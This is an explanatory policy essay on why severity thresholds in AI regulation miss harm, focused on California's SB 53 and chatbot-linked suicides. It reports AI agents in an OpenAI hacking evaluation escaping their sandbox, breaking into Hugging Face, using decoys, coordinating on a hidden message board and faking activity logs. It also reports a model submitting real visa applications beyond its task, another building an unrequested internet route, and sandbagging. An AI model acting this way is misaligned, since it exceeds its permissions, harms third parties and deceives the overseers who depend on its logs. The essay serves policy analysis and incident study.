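# Why AI risk categories built on severity thresholds leak at the boundary

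## What a severity threshold is and how it can miss harm

A severity threshold is a stated level of harm, or of something thought to predict harm, below which a rule or commitment does not apply. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have used these thresholds to decide which AI systems need testing, reporting or extra security. A law may cover only accidents that kill more than 50 people, or only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. A company may promise stronger safeguards only for models that can help someone build a weapon.

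*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The report notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. An accident or a model just under the line can therefore be almost as bad as one just over it, yet receive less scrutiny.

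### Harm, capability and compute

A harm threshold defines a risk by its outcome. For example, California and New York laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage (summarized in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, 2023).

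A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The same order also set a compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^26 operations would take roughly half a million chips running for a week.

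Harm is an outcome, while capability and compute are proxies for it. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute goes with lower loss (the model's prediction error), lower loss goes with more capability, and more capability goes with more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". Capability is more closely related to risk, but risk also depends heavily on who has access to the model and how well its targets can defend themselves. Harm thresholds avoid the proxy problem, but nobody can count deaths before a model's release, so a harm threshold in a pre-release rule has to rely on a forecast.

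Which models a rule covers depends on the quantity its threshold measures. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's threshold is based on "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that the same capability can meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering DeepMind's threshold.

Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to an Institute for Law & AI article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI published their company frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. That year, leading developers also promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments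 to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

### The case for drawing a line

Rules cost money to follow and enforce, and most AI models are harmless enough that detailed scrutiny would be wasted on them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, and about $7 million for a run of 10^25. A threshold that high leaves out startups and university groups without a written exemption, so regulators, who have few staff, can concentrate on a handful of companies.

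A numerical threshold also gives legal certainty. A developer can estimate training compute while planning the run, so it knows its duties in advance. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity can be known its "determination time." Developers can know compute before training, test results only after training, and real-world impact only after release. A duty about how to handle training data makes little sense if the developer learns a year later that it applies. Outsiders can also check compute, since cloud providers already record chip-hours to bill for them.

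Those advantages belong mostly to compute, the crudest of the three quantities, and its defenders accept that its role should be limited. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds only as an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, with capability tests then deciding which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical. They say that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it probably works best as an easily applied first screen. They argue, among other reasons, that compute does not measure how widely people use a model, and that developers are moving computing from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

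### Accumulation

Harm can escape a threshold by arriving in small pieces. Suppose that n incidents cause harms h₁, h₂, … hₙ. The total is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

A rule with a threshold T for single incidents covers only

V(T) = the sum of those hᵢ that are greater than T

and the harm it misses is H − V(T).

Take a rule that applies to "more than 50 deaths in a single incident". If one incident kills 51 people, the total number of deaths (H) and the number the rule covers (V) are both 51. If a thousand incidents kill one person each, H is 1,000, almost twenty times as high, but V is 0.

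Real harms often have this second shape. The FBI's 2024 figures for internet crime, which Anterola and colleagues cite, show $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints. That averages out at about $19,000 per complaint, while the total is more than sixteen times the billion-dollar figure in California's law, which counts damage from a single incident. (The FBI figures cover online crime of every kind, with or without AI.)

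Three repairs are available, and they behave quite differently on the two cases.

| Rule | One incident, 51 deaths | 1,000 incidents, one death each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 deaths in one incident | Covered | Missed |
| Lower T: more than 10 deaths in one incident | Covered | Missed |
| Lower T: any death | Covered | Covered, as 1,000 separate cases |
| Add up: more than 50 deaths in a year from one developer's products | Covered | Covered from the 51st death, if one developer is behind them all |
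| Change the quantity: more than 45 million monthly users | Depends on the product's reach | Depends on the product's reach |

Lowering T does not help here until T is as small as a single incident. Even a threshold of "more than one death" excludes all thousand incidents. A threshold of "any death" includes them all, along with many accidents from which a regulator would learn little. Bommasani and colleagues raise this problem for incident reporting. They note that reporting systems in other fields have suffered from criteria so broad that useful reports were lost among uninformative ones, and they advise starting with a narrow definition and widening it as reports come in.

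When T is a compute threshold, lowering it can block too much legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing behind several harmful campaigns with that behind common academic and business tasks, and finds that every ordinary task needed more than any of the campaigns. The computing for a single academic experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Any T low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop all of the ordinary tasks too.

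**Adding up** keeps T at 50 but applies it to the total from a group of incidents. Somebody then has to decide whether to group incidents by model, developer, or type of failure. If the thousand deaths are spread evenly over 25 developers, each developer has 40, which is below the threshold. The method also depends on records of the small incidents, so it needs a second, much lower threshold for reporting them.

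One alternative is to measure something other than deaths per incident. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of the harm they have caused. Such a threshold can bring a popular chatbot into scope before anyone dies, but it would miss a specialist tool with few users that kills 51 people at once. Anterola and colleagues prefer expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success for each type of attack, then adds up the results. This sum includes small harms, but its inputs are weak, since most of the parameters in their cyber model are their own illustrative estimates.

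There is a reasonable defence of leaving accumulated small harms out of a catastrophe threshold, because product liability, criminal law and rules on particular uses of AI exist for ordinary harms. Heim and Koessler also argue that most AI requirements should not depend on training compute. On this view, a catastrophe threshold is one instrument among several and shouldn't be expected to replace the others. The defence fails wherever those other laws don't cover the small harms.

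### Gaming

Threshold gaming means changing a product, process or measurement to fall below a threshold without reducing the harm the threshold stands for. Gaming has to be intentional, so a developer who trains a small model because it can't afford a large one isn't gaming the threshold. Evidence of gaming would be an internal document that reveals the intent, a redesign right after a rule takes effect, or bunching, which is an unusual number of cases just under a threshold. Bunching shows that people respond to the threshold, but it doesn't show why they do.

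The proxies differ in how easily developers can game them. Heim and Koessler think compute is fairly robust, because with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability. Capability tests are easier to game, because a company can choose which tests to run, or train a model to do badly on a known benchmark while keeping the underlying skill. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

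Some work questions that confidence in compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four techniques for reaching frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, and finds that no existing compute threshold covers inference. The Institute for Law & AI article predicts that some firms will find "creative ways" of accounting for compute or outsource part of the work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

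### Measurement error near the line

Tests determine which side of a capability threshold a model is on, and tests are noisy. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The point estimate is 20 percent, but the exact confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. If a rule set the threshold at a 30 percent success rate, we couldn't tell from this result which side the model was on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts in one report and 6 of 10 in a later one.

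They propose fixing the number of attempts, the test software and the computing budget in advance, and triggering safeguards when the lower end of the confidence interval rises above zero. Fixing the conditions helps, because success rates kept rising as the testers allowed more computing per attempt. The confidence interval helps less, because with their method the lower end is above zero as soon as one attempt succeeds, so the rule triggers safeguards whenever the model completes the attack at least once. In a test of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent has about a 35 percent chance of failing every time and not triggering safeguards.

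Compute thresholds are less noisy, but they have a different ambiguity about which compute to count. The EU's rules include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, and synthetic data generation, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14 percent would be under a 10^26 threshold by their method and over it by the EU's.

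### Drift

Drift occurs when a fixed threshold loses its meaning as technology changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing. The Institute for Law & AI article cites estimates that, for language models, algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that rate had held from October 2023 to October 2026, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 6 × 10^24 at the end, a sixteenth as much. An unchanged threshold would miss it.

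Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more companies, because the computing that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles roughly every two years and frontier training runs have grown about fourfold a year. Lowering the threshold would keep the same capabilities covered, while raising it would spare smaller firms. Heim and Koessler think it could reasonably move either way, depending also on how well society learns to cope with the models. California legislators tried a combined test in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing before it was covered.

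A threshold can also move without anyone changing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition never goes out of date, but how many systems it covers depends on the speed of progress. If progress stalls, last year's best score is nearly as high as this year's, so very few systems qualify. A system with dangerous skills in one field but poor general scores is excluded however fast progress is.

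Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its number, and US federal policy has now dropped compute as the metric. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" in a voluntary scheme. This tracks the danger more closely but gives up much of the legal certainty that made thresholds attractive. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News (2026) reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

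## California's frontier AI law and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Since January, California had required frontier developers to report serious AI incidents to the state. Officials decided that this one fell below the threshold because of how the legislature had defined a reportable incident.

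### Who the law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. Two thresholds determine which developers it covers. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

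Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. They must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

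The revenue threshold weakens enforcement. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large ones. A young company that trains a very big model before it has much revenue therefore faces no civil penalty under the act if it fails to report an incident.

The law's harm threshold is its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

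- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Losses in share value don't count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The July 2025 draft set a higher threshold for deaths, at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

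The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, had no single-incident limit. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Suppose a model attacks 120 water utilities and each attack causes $5 million in damage. The total is $600 million, which exceeds SB 1047's threshold. Under SB 53, each attack would count separately and reach only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold, unless someone could show that all 120 were one incident. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide.

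SB 1047's definition, though, used the word "series" only for attacks on critical infrastructure, so it was not a general rule for adding up harms. A separate clause on crimes by poorly supervised models set the same $500 million threshold without specifying whether the damage had to come from one incident or several.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

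1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm comes from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", as defined above.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or a bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

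New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term as California's law does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce an anonymized annual summary.

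### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of challenges called ExploitGym. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

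The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the library service, gave themselves higher privileges, and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine that could reach the internet. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the challenges, and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to reach its production database. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that some were decoys that obscured the agents' activity.

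Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody was physically hurt.

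In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave more details after investigating with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they left notes for each other, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

### The three categories that need actual harm

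The category for model weights doesn't fit the attack, because public accounts don't describe anyone taking or altering a frontier model's weights. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's unreleased model and posted it online, the category would have applied only if someone had been hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower section has a wider version of the category, which adds "damage to, or loss of, property". That wording might cover a theft of weights that hurts no one, but the legislature did not use it for incident reports.

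The attack falls outside the law's catastrophe category only because of its size. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three things on the law's list. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

Most people would call what happened a loss of control, but that category also requires a death or bodily injury, so the theft of five datasets doesn't count toward it. The injury requirement excludes milder cases too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself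 reported the episode.

The legislature chose this result in its September 2025 amendments, which, according to a California State Assembly summary, narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

### The deception category

The deception category is the only one that requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, but all of its conditions must hold at once.

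First, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they might have been using every available means of solving the task, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide it. The decoys don't settle the matter, because they were aimed at Hugging Face and the law requires deception of the developer. METR's August finding about the faked logs is much better evidence, since a company monitors its agents partly by reading their logs. The attack now probably meets this condition.

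Readers of the law disagree most directly about its exclusion for evaluations. KQED took it to cover the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks inside a closed environment.

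Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also built itself a route to the wider internet. Reporting the requested breakout would tell the state little. The unrequested second step is more like the Hugging Face attack. If the exclusion covered everything that happens during a test, it would exempt from reporting the situations in which companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

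The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe somewhat, and that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

There is also a case that the attack materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an unsupervised cyberattack on a real company, a kind of conduct named in the definition of catastrophic risk, and their choice of target had little to do with how much harm they could do. They might have attacked a hospital network in the same way if it had held the same answers. But the law gives no baseline for measuring an "increase", and nobody can estimate the probability of a billion-dollar attack precisely enough to say when it has materially changed. In practice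 the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met, and if it decides that it isn't, the state may never learn that the question arose.

### What officials and analysts concluded

Arnold and Llerena found uncertainty in every part of the deception category and called the overall answer unclear. Bailey, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote on July 27 that the attack would not have triggered a report under California, Illinois or New York law. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident".

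Bailey's article and Snow's testimony came before METR published its finding on the faked logs. That finding removes one good reason for a "no", and the strongest remaining reason is the condition on catastrophic risk. The spokesperson's point is fair for an ordinary data breach at an AI company, which has nothing to do with the dangers of frontier models. It is less persuasive for this attack, which the company's own models carried out.

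The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. The METR and Redwood investigation answered only some of these questions. OpenAI limited it to activity from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

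### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text mostly supports him. It required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways. The attack closely matches two of them, a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. An incident did not have to involve injury or deception, and the bill did not exclude evaluations.

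SB 1047 did include a test of increased risk, so a company could still have argued that an attack in which five datasets were stolen didn't demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties. That argument would have been harder to make because the increase didn't have to be "material". The reporting deadline was also shorter, at 72 hours, and started as soon as the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company that noticed irregular activity in May would have had to consider that deadline well before July.

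The table compares how three rules would treat five cases. The last column follows Arnold and Llerena's proposal that reporting should depend on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or shows that safety measures failed. The entries for SB 1047 and the proposal are interpretations of their wording, since neither is law.

| Case | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
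| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hugging Face attack | No, according to the state; unclear, according to LawAI | Probably | Yes |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Yes |
| 20 stray visa applications | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| A breakout that the tester asked for | No | Doubtful | Only if the result is surprising |
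| Loss of control that injures one person | Yes | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Yes |

SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 in some ways, but it would have counted only incidents that raised the risk of critical harm. It could therefore have missed an accident that injured one person, which SB 53 covers.

### Calls to change the law

On August 22, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law.

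Wiener's emphasis, and perhaps his view, shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that critics of SB 1047 had been wrong to dismiss the risks it addressed as science fiction. Two members of Congress who had opposed that bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

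Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of only part of the law. By January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they report, so changing it would take a separate decision by the legislature.

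It isn't clear whether OpenAI's request led to any amendment. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, still described getting the government enough information on serious incidents as something California needed to do. On November 30, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

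In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so, Hoefer reports. But the practices that federal agencies then published were voluntary. A bill in Congress called FRONTIER would go further. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill has four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline.

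Europe's rules did apply to the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities and that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

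On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's public nuisance provisions, which are older and more general than SB 53. The complaint's introduction, Xinhua's account of the suit, and Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* don't mention SB 53.

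That doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Some of the allegations also overlap with SB 53's requirements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, while SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

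Neither of the older laws has a threshold for deaths or dollars. Bonta only has to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, or that they interfered with rights the public shares, not that the attack was catastrophic. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the court could also order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

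The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that figure, which also depends on what counts as a loss of control. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. According to Smalley, OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and notified the affected organizations.

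If the figure is right and none of the 80 incidents injured anyone, SB 53's loss-of-control category did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The state learned of the number through an investigation that Bonta announced in September and a subpoena on September 30. Even then, according to the complaint, OpenAI supplied mostly public material and redacted messages. The general laws did reach a case that the threshold missed, as defenders of high thresholds would expect, but only after a company had been hacked and the attack had become public.

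### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Adding up harms, the repair for accumulation, doesn't help with near misses, because the sum of 80 zeros is zero. What grows with each one is the chance that the next will be worse. If each loss of control had an independent probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 80 would be

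1 − (1 − p)^80

For p = 0.1 percent this is about 8 percent, and for p = 1 percent it is about 55 percent. Nobody knows the real value of p. Records of near misses are one of the few ways to learn about it, since they show how often controls fail and what stopped each failure from spreading.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or increased the risk to the public, until someone has investigated it. SB 53 makes those findings a condition of reporting, although one purpose of reporting is to produce them. And if companies have to report only mass harm, most reports will be about incidents the state already knows about.

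The main objection is the volume of reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that useful reports can get lost among trivial ones. That concern applies here, and the Office of Emergency Services has to review every report that developers file. The number of reports depends heavily on what developers are required to report. If the complaint's figure is typical, a rule limited to escapes from a test environment might produce hundreds of reports a year across all the large labs, which a small team could read. A rule covering every action that a user didn't ask for would include the everyday mistakes of millions of agents.

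Finding wording between those two is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the central term in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, a term the government still had not finally defined four years later. That delay is a problem for Arnold and Llerena, who want regulators to be able to refine the definition over time. Such a broad power keeps a law from going out of date, but it can also delay when reporting begins.

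Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI's statements to investigators are now evidence against it, and a rival that tested less and disclosed nothing doesn't have this problem. Arnold and Llerena make the general point that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to cooperative companies than to silent ones. They propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking, and would let companies combine and anonymize some reports. They would accept periodic reports for most incidents. Where speed matters, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency.

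Their most useful suggestion is to set broader triggers for lighter duties. An incident report under SB 53 needs little more than a date and a paragraph, so there is not much reason to limit reporting to deaths, injuries and proven deception. A high threshold makes more sense for burdensome duties, such as outside investigations or halting a model.

Even a broad reporting duty on frontier developers would miss some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment showing that openly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer controls such a worm or would necessarily know about it. SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. It also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency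 Services can choose whether to review those reports, while it must review the ones from developers.

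## Chatbot harms that never reach a catastrophe definition

Families blame chatbots for a growing number of deaths. Because each death happened separately, none reaches the threshold in California's rule, which counts only harm from a single incident.

California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably exclude suicides linked to chatbots even if they happened together, because aiding a suicide is a separate crime there and isn't among the crimes the definition lists.

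### What OpenAI's figures show

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied those percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users to get the numbers of people in the last column below.

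| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. They also depend on software that looks for rare events in a huge number of chats. OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. If 0.06 percent of users were at risk, a detector that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would still flag 0.15 percent of users, and about two out of three flags would be wrong. OpenAI didn't publish its real error rates, so 1.2 million could be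 far too high or far too low.

Even if the figure were exact, it would count people in distress, not deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023 and about 49,000 Americans died by it, or roughly 260 people with serious thoughts of suicide for every death.

Some of ChatGPT's users would also die by suicide if chatbots didn't exist. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year, or 1,400 a week. (ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age and country, so their real baseline could be higher or lower.)

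The number that matters for policy is the difference chatbots make:

extra deaths = N × (r₁ − r₀)

where N is the number of users, r₁ is their suicide rate and r₀ is the rate they would have had without chatbots. OpenAI's figures supply neither rate. If chatbots raised the rate by 1 percent, from 9 to 9.09 per 100,000, they would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, more than fourteen times the number in California's definition. If they lowered it by 1 percent, they would prevent 720. National suicide totals can change by more than 1 percent from one year to the next for other reasons, so neither effect would stand out.

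OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of ChatGPT replies that fell short of its standards for suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the new version met the standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous one. But OpenAI didn't publish the rate of bad replies in ordinary use, before or after the update, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.2 million people received one. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

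### Research on cause

Recent studies don't settle whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. The most direct evidence is a collection of complaints.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health, or from their relatives, partners and friends. Many described delusional beliefs that the chatbot had seemed to confirm during intensive use. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide. The researchers included only people who came forward and didn't verify their accounts, so they present the results as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

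Comparing chatbot users with other people wouldn't settle the question either, because people in distress may seek out chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combined an analysis of how people with mental health concerns use AI with a survey of people who had turned to it in distress. The paper notes that such people often struggle to get timely help, and that earlier research links feeling like a burden with suicidal thoughts. If people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone, its users will include many who were already at high risk. The suicide rate among users would then be high even if the chatbot had no effect, or helped.

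A better test would take a safeguard that a company introduced in different places at different times and compare similar users before and after it. That would require chat records and death records, and no single institution holds both. OpenAI can see a conversation but usually can't tell whether a user who stops writing has died or lost interest, and a coroner may never see the chats.

### What the lawsuits allege

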